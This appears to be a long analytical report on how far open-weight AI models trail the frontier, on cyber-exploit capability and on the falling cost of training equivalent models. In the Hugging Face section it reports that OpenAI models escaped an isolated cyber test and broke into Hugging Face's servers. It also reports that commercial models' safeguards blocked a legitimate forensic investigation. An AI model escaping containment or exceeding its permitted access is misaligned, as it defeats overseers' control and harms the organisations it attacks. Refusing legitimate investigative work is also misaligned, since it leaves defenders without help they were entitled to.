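Experts interpret K3's results differently. According to Interconnects, K3 cut the lag from a disputed six to nine months to roughly three to five. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* argues that the model does better on benchmarks than it is likely to do in practice, and that its preliminary ECI lies exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models, so K3 continued their steady improvement. Similarly, K3 scores higher than Fable 5 in Cloutier and colleagues' own average of agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable for their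 daily work.

The two indexes lead to different forecasts. If the trends in the Artificial Analysis index continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and a frozen copy of an American model would then have no lead over free downloads even on the day it was stored. The ECI trend lines never cross. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, whereas the Artificial Analysis index uses benchmark weights that people chose. The FrontierMath results support that preference, at least for mathematics. But the AA-Briefcase result suggests that K3 really is close to the frontier in office work, and Artificial Analysis designed its index around that kind of work.

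When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) expressed some disbelief that Chinese developers could stay so close, and observed that American companies "can't seem to pull away in capabilities" despite their far greater resources. However, the US government's testing centre had judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, to be behind the American frontier overall, though probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026).

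### Different lags for different work

Lags measured since then have been at the long end of the range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two measurements from the autumn of 2026. In September, Ament and Burnham tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. In October, Lee and Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability. No new average for the whole index has appeared since the one from May.

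The evidence suggests that the lag is short in some fields and long in others. In programming and office work done by agents, the best open-weight models are one to six months behind. Developers can train models on these tasks cheaply because the results are easy to check, and customers pay for them. Across a broad mix of tasks, the lag is four to seven months, depending on how strictly one defines a match. For advanced mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and spatial reasoning, it is about seven to ten months, though flaws in the private tests may have added a month or more to the upper figure.

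Someone who has the weights of an open model that matches a closed one may also be unable to run it. K3 needs dozens of data-centre chips, and in AA-Briefcase it took nearly an hour per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the average cost per task on its index at $0.94 for K3, about the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Small models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

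Someone who stored a frontier model today could therefore expect open-weight models to match it at programming in about half a year. Matching it at mathematics would probably take most of a year, and so would matching its general ability with a model that runs on a home computer. These estimates assume that frontier models are on sale, because other developers can study and imitate a model more easily when they can use it. They also assume that the best publicly available model is the best in existence, which was not true for part of 2026.

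## Cyber capability: an older model against an opponent with a newer one

Testers have measured cyber security more closely than any other use in which a model may face an opponent. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier in finding software flaws and building attacks that use them. How quickly an older model stops being useful against someone with a newer one is a separate question, and the answer differs between attackers and defenders.

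### Four to eight months behind

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest suit someone with ten years in the field. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take an expert 20 hours.

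On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

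For the lag in months to be longer on long tasks, open-weight models must be further behind in something that short tasks hardly test, such as keeping to a plan for hours or recovering from a mistake. Accumulated errors alone can't explain the longer lag. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 32 steps in a row 52% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so 19% of the time. But accumulation widens the difference between any two models, including two closed ones, so it doesn't change which older model the open one matches. GLM-5.2's runs are consistent with a weakness that short tasks hardly test, because it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then made no further progress. However, AISI can't tell from the runs whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task.

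The difference between four months and seven is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about two and a half months apart, so matching only the earlier one adds that much to the lag. AISI also has fewer ranges than short tasks and treats range results as weaker evidence.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in the same month with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall capability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as the holder of a copy would.

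A model four months behind still scored far below the newest models. ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in building exploits (working attacks based on a software flaw) from 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, control of the target, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

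In October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, a version of the index for cyber capability. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so that lag puts it level with the frontier of January or February 2026, roughly where AISI and CAISI had already placed GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.3 is clearly the stronger model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it fully succeeded on 4% of a set of hard exploit tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. So the rise in the lag from four months to six or seven probably comes at least partly from the choice of tests.

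In Z.ai's own results, the gap between its GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of detecting flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Many older cyber benchmarks were already too easy to separate the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, so they understate the lag.

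The longest estimate comes from the security company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months before GLM-5.3. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, however, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

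### Older models with more computing power

Lyptus Research measured cyber capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models lag the closed frontier by 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. At that pace, a frozen copy of a frontier model would, after a year, manage tasks less than a quarter as long as those the newest frontier model could. The newest models in the data are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps since its testing began, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a copy may now fall behind faster.

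More computing power can make up for some of the difference. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, as much as ten months of progress at the measured rate. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

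But more computation helps only if the model can use it. GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones even with a limit of 100 million tokens, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

### Attackers lose flaws, defenders face new ones

An attacker with an old model can still find the same kinds of flaw, but defenders with newer models may already have fixed them. For example, in a joint project with Mozilla, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe and released fixes in Firefox 148. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

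By the time Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 in June, giving everyone roughly Opus 4.6's level of skill, Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and several hundred others. GLM-5.2 was therefore probably less useful for attacking an up-to-date copy of Firefox than it would have been before those fixes, though it was no less useful against software that nobody updates.

A defender with an old model can still fix the flaws it can find in their software, which keeps out attackers whose models are no better. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, and a newer model can find or exploit flaws that the old one can't. A defender who relied on K3 to judge the 41 flaws in the ExploitBench results would have seen no demonstration that any of them could give an attacker control, and might have put off fixing some of the 20 or so that stronger models used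 to gain control.

The attacker's copy therefore loses value when users install fixes, which can take days for a browser and years for hospital equipment, while the defender's copy loses value as soon as attackers get a better model.

### The Firefox fixes that had not reached users

A fix can also help an attacker for a while. Firefox is open-source, so a security fix can appear in its public code before users receive the update. Anyone who studies the fix can learn about the flaw while most copies of the browser still have it.

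On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that these were all the releases between 17 September and 26 October, and that the model took 12 to 48 hours for each.

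GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier by Epoch AI's own measure, but the lag made little difference here because Mozilla had already done the work of finding most of the flaws. If users receive a fix *u* days after it becomes public and an attacker needs *e* days to build an exploit from it, then

days for which the exploit works = u − e

Suppose users receive the update after a week. An older model that needs two days leaves the attacker five days before the update arrives, which is enough, and a newer one that needs half a day leaves six and a half. Shortening *u* to one day would make the older model too slow to be useful, so the software company's update schedule can matter more than which model the attacker has.

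The strongest models still succeed more often. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also build some, but fewer.

Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* stresses that Epoch AI's researchers worked in a specially prepared environment, so not every user could repeat the attack. A similar attempt on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Each of the six Firefox exploits also relied on a further, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found anew each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

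That last flaw weakens the argument that defenders with newer models leave nothing for older ones to find. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of bugs in April, but an open-weight model still found a serious bug in the autumn. Each published fix can also show attackers where a flaw was, so a company that fixes 423 bugs in a month has to deliver the updates quickly.

### Why Hugging Face used a model it could run itself

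Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. OpenAI later said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had done this after escaping from an isolated test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct the break-in from more than 17,000 records of the models' actions.

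华 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it investigated the attack. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. The attack data, including the passwords and keys in it, stayed on the company's systems.

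Hugging Face didn't name the models that had blocked its requests. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that Claude Fable 5 passes cyber questions to an older model and that GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was much weaker than the model that had attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best in The Last Ones, while GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through. But GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the records of the attack, which is easier than carrying one out. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the model's advantage to control, not performance.

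GLM-5.2 investigated the attack after Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which also uses language models, had raised the alarm. Some headlines overstate its role by crediting it with stopping the attack. The model was only a month old, so the case doesn't show that a copy from 2024 or 2025 could have done the same work.

OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted users. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, argues that American companies should extend such controlled access instead of removing their safeguards. Such access would have solved the problem in July if it had already been in place. But it depends on the provider's permission, and people keep copies of weights partly in case they lose that permission. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model that runs on their own machines.

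### A period to prepare, and who can use it

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone has equally strong models without safeguards. On this view, even a temporary lag of four to seven months is useful.

One test suggests that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos Preview after about four months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview produced complete exploits in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about open-weight models, but the Firefox report supports its claim that GLM-5.3 can build serious exploits.

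The developer of an open-weight model can lengthen the period by delaying the release of the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai also published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects.

The main objection is that most defenders can't use the time. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that defenders were denied Mythos while attackers gained an open model close to the frontier that they could run unmonitored. Those defenders spend the period waiting with no better model than the one attackers are about to get. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concludes that all defenders need powerful, unrestricted models, especially open ones.

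Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI disagrees, arguing in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. jyn, in *a year to fix security*, is more hopeful about using frontier models to find the flaws in time, but thinks the hard part is getting the fixes installed.

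Mozilla's record supports both AISI and its critics. The company fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in a month because it had early access to a strong model and a quick way to update its users, but it missed at least one bug that GLM-5.3 found. A hospital usually has neither advantage. Giving it a better model, or a copy of its own, would help it identify its vulnerable machines, but it would still have to wait for the manufacturers' fixes and find a time to install them.

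## The falling cost of training an equivalent model

Anyone who has a model's preserved weights avoids the cost of training it again. That saving shrinks every year because cheaper chips, better methods and better data reduce the cost of training an equally capable model. The cost of reproducing one early model is well documented, but researchers have to infer the trend for larger models, and their estimates differ widely.

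### GPT-2 for less than fifty dollars

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version until November because it feared misuse. Training that version took a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on average across 22 tests. This took three hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $73, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year.

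By March 2026, Karpathy and a contributor had cut the time to two hours, mainly by switching to a better collection of training text. At the same hourly price, that run costs about $48. This is nearly 900 times less than OpenAI paid, which is equivalent to the cost falling by a factor of 2.6 each year.

Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the 600-fold drop splits roughly into factors of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. Without the hardware factor, the drop is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This yearly rate is the one to compare with *g* in the replacement-cost formula, because the formula holds chip prices constant. Apart from the hardware trend, though, the split is mostly guesswork.

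The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, controls for hardware by keeping the chips fixed. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set accuracy in predicting text as fast as they can on eight H100s. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a starting time of 45 minutes in early 2024 and a record of 3 minutes by January 2025. The record was 81.2 seconds by May 2026, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), and Wang (2026) reported 77.34 seconds in June. At Karpathy's hourly price, the cost of a run fell from $18 to about 50 cents in roughly two years.

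That is nearly 6 times a year on average, but most of the improvement came early. Contestants improved by a factor of 15 in the first year but only 2.2 in the next sixteen months, even though AI agents had joined in (described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The May record took 0.6 seconds off the previous one and followed dozens of failed experiments. Early contestants could apply techniques that researchers had developed since 2019, while later ones had to find new techniques.

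The cost of matching other models has fallen at a similar or somewhat faster rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training GPT-3 in 2020 would have cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which implies that the cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of at least 3.8 a year. Both rates include the effect of cheaper chips.

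### From three times a year to sixty

Developers rarely publish what large models cost to train, and they don't retrain old ones to measure the current cost. Researchers therefore estimate algorithmic efficiency, the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed capability, by comparing many models of different ages and sizes.

In the best-known estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this compounds to a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. But the data end before the first reasoning models and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The later training that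 turns the model into a useful assistant has since improved a great deal.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate from the ability scores behind the ECI. They assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training computation *F* like this:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* measures how much ability improves with more computation, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same generation of Meta's Llama models, which share methods and data. The growth rate of *b* comes from frontier models. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

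The result depends heavily on *k*. Estimating *k* from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Including statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50. Using every model with a known amount of training computation gives about 3, but this method probably underestimates the effect of better algorithms, because newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more computation.

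Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *The Price of Progress*, starting from the price of using models. They collected prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and calculated what it cost to run each model on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. To separate technical progress from competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because any company can host them. After they also removed the effect of falling hardware prices, the decline was about a factor of 3 per year.

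This figure is for running a model, not training one, so its agreement with the 2024 estimate may be a coincidence. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which lowers the cost of producing good answers but not the cost of training the large model.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's figures for their training computation and their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less computation than any before them. On the median line, the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores with better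 data puts the factor at about 60.

Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix. Their results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered them less reliable than their main estimate. MIRI's author thinks the direct method deserves more trust than they gave it, since their main estimate takes its *k* from only twelve Llama models. But the author's forecast for the following year, about 20 times with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, is well below the headline estimate.

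### Why it is cheaper to follow

MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached. Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress, which is the gain in efficiency when developers reach a new level.

Followers can use existing models to write or filter their training data, including by distillation. They also know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how to reach it, so they waste less effort on methods that don't work.

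The first model to reach a level may also have used far more computation than it needed. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in MIRI's data to pass one of the scores. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did about as well with what is estimated to be a fraction of the computation. The difference came from xAI using more computation, not from training becoming several times more efficient in a week.

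For the holder of a frozen copy, catch-up progress is the relevant rate, because someone has already reached the copy's level. The rate will depend on how efficiently the developer trained the model. Wastefully trained weights lose their replacement value quickly, since even a competitor with ordinary methods can match them with much less computation, while efficiently trained weights should keep their value for longer. In MIRI's data, the computation needed to match GPT-4's level fell by a factor of about 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025.

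### Could the fast estimates be wrong?

One objection is that newer models look efficient because their developers trained them for the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks contain. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but few people want that information and no benchmark measures it.

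So a cheap new model may match an old one on benchmarks but not in everything. Ho and colleagues tested how much tuning for benchmarks might raise the scores. They calculated each model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which large developers had published results and once from ten on which they had not. Ability averaged 0.12 units higher on the first group, about two months of progress, and randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced a difference nearly as large. By their formula, 0.12 units is equivalent to about doubling the training computation. Even if tuning caused the whole difference, it would explain a one-time factor of two, not a factor of 16 every year. But this is an average over models, so the few cheap models that set MIRI's trend lines could have been tuned much more heavily.

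Leaked test questions also favour newer models, because old questions have had more time to spread. The comparison of benchmarks would not detect a leak that affected both groups equally. Private tests are a better check, and open-weight models trail by about four months more on those than on public ones. Suppose a model appears to match a leader from twelve months earlier with a twentieth of the computation, but really matches only one from sixteen months earlier. The true saving would then be at most 9.5 times a year instead of 20, a large correction that would still leave the rate well above 3.

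A model trained to reason at length gets better answers from the same amount of training, but uses more computation on every question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. This gain happened only once, so a trend line from an ordinary model to a reasoning model will be steeper than the long-term rate.

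Two of MIRI's lines avoid most of this problem because they start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, which was already a reasoning model. They still fall by factors of 17 and 26 a year. But later models may reason for longer than R1 did, so part of the saving in training may be offset by a higher cost per answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which came seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, did better with about a tenth of the training computation, but it costs more to use because it writes much more before answering.

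The figures for training computation are another weakness. Most are outside estimates, and because the method always picks the model with the lowest figure, an estimate that is far too low will set the trend. In an early version of MIRI's analysis, mistaken figures for a couple of models helped push the result to about 200 times a year. The corrected trend lines still range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, depending on the score. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of computation, lowers the average from about 60 to 44 times a year but leaves the median at 16.

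The median is therefore more believable than the average, though tuning and leaked questions probably make even the median somewhat too high. The 2024 estimate of 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress, because it leaves out later training and most of what followers learn from existing models. A rate between 6 and 20 times a year fits the evidence best, though a rate outside that range would not be surprising.

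### Savings that a stored model already contains

It is also unclear whether past savings will continue. To find out where the historical gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate results, because the gains overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76, far short of the historical gain of 22,000.

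They argue that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of about 350. A second gain, which also matters more in larger runs, came from a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more text.

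With these two changes included, the estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. This estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If it is right, it would explain why the cost of training GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has fallen only about twofold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. It would also mean that large developers have gained more than small ones from the same discoveries.

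The developer of a model stored in 2026 already used the Transformer and the corrected rule, so neither can make that model cheaper to replace. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading the choice of comparison can be. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that learning methods have never improved both rapidly and steadily. Apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, it puts the gain since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Using chips more efficiently can save a lot at first, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. The speedrun also had large early savings and smaller later ones.

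The post also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better algorithms make training about 4 times more efficient each year. That would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which the post's author finds impossible to believe. Double counting could explain why the guess is too high. Suppose a company buys more chips and its efficiency drops from 60% to 40% because the chips are harder to coordinate. When engineers get it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain, although its figures for computing power already include the extra chips. This is more a reason for doubt than a refutation, because the author admits to having no experience of training language models and Amodei has a great deal.

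Neither critique rules out rapid catch-up progress, because both leave room for better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the model designs and public training data of 2019 with those of 2025, and found that better data had contributed more than better designs. They warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered, and their small-scale test could have missed gains that appear only in large models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI also considers it possible that most of the measured progress is due to data, and adds that changing some assumptions could shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

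If most of the savings come from data, the cost of computation will fall faster than the total cost of replacing a model. Some of the best web datasets are free, and Karpathy used one. But the leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data written by experts, which they do not share. A newcomer would have to pay for similar data, obtain it from an existing model or do without.

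### Replacing a $100 million model

The table applies three of the yearly rates to a model whose training cost $100 million. It holds chip prices constant.

| Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | $5 million | $250,000 | 1.5 years |

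If the computing power available per dollar keeps rising by 30% a year, the costs will be about a quarter lower after one year and 40% lower after two. The MIRI author's interval leaves the cost very uncertain. At the low end, 2 times a year, the model would still cost $25 million to replace after two years. At the high end, 200 times a year, it would cost $2,500, which is hard to believe and suggests that such a rate could not last.

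Even at the slowest rate in the table, many companies and most governments could afford to train an equivalent model after two years. At the fastest rate, a university department could. However, these costs cover only one successful training run, not failed attempts, and they assume that the newcomer can get the chips. Training also takes weeks or months, whereas a holder can start using a stored copy the same day. The copy therefore stays valuable longest to people who expect to be cut off from chips or expertise, because a low market price doesn't help them.

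### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets better performance for the same money. Falling costs therefore make old capabilities more widely available without necessarily bringing anyone closer to the leader.

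If the cost of training an equivalent model falls by a factor of 6 each year, a developer that spends $10 million on each model can match the current model of a developer that spends $100 million after about fifteen months. This takes just over two years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about nine months if it falls by a factor of 20. But the larger developer will also have improved its models by then. Based on Ho and colleagues' estimates, better methods and data raise ability by roughly 7 ECI points a year when computation is constant, so the larger developer gains about 9 points in fifteen months. Spending ten times as much is also worth about 9 points, so the gap between the two developers stays about the same.

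The gap grows if the leader increases its spending faster than everyone else, as large developers have done. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, in which case followers get only part of the saving. Someone who holds a frozen copy and trains nothing is worse off than both the leader and the followers, because equally good models become cheap to train and the frontier moves away at the full 14 to 15 points a year.

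Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little value. On these tasks the leader's advantage disappears, and an old copy stays nearly as useful as the newest model, although it also becomes easy to replace. In competitive uses such as trading, however, even a small advantage can bring most of the reward.

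### Cheaper to run as well

Someone who wants to replace a copy must be able to both train and run the new model. Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by one year, so the hardware requirements for running an equivalent model also fall quickly.

The copy never becomes more efficient, although its holder can move it to cheaper chips. If newer models need a third as much computation each year for equal results, as the estimate in *The Price of Progress* implies, after two years the copy uses nine times as much computation as an equally good new model. The difference would be larger for a copy of a leading model. On a test of graduate-level science, the price of results in the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. Competition and cheaper chips caused part of these declines, so they overstate how far the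 copy falls behind in efficiency.

A holder who pays for electricity and chips would therefore have reason to switch to a newer model long before the old one stopped being good enough. But the doubts about benchmark training apply especially to small models. They have fewer parameters to store facts in, so a large old model may still contain facts that a small new one with the same benchmark score lacks.

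## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: copying a method that was not published

Part of the fall in training costs comes from followers learning how the leader built its models. A leader can try to prevent this by keeping its methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1, its first reasoning model. But 4.3 months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model.

### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

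OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), describes the training method in general terms. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This improved o1's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Through this training, it learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when stuck.

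OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Rivals could see from this that the method worked and that more computing power would improve the results.

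OpenAI did not disclose how large o1 was, how its training algorithm worked, which questions it was trained on or what earned a reward. It published a few full chains of thought as examples, but gave users only a summary written by the model. OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as one reason for withholding the rest, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes to mean stopping rivals from training on o1's reasoning.

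### How DeepSeek trained R1

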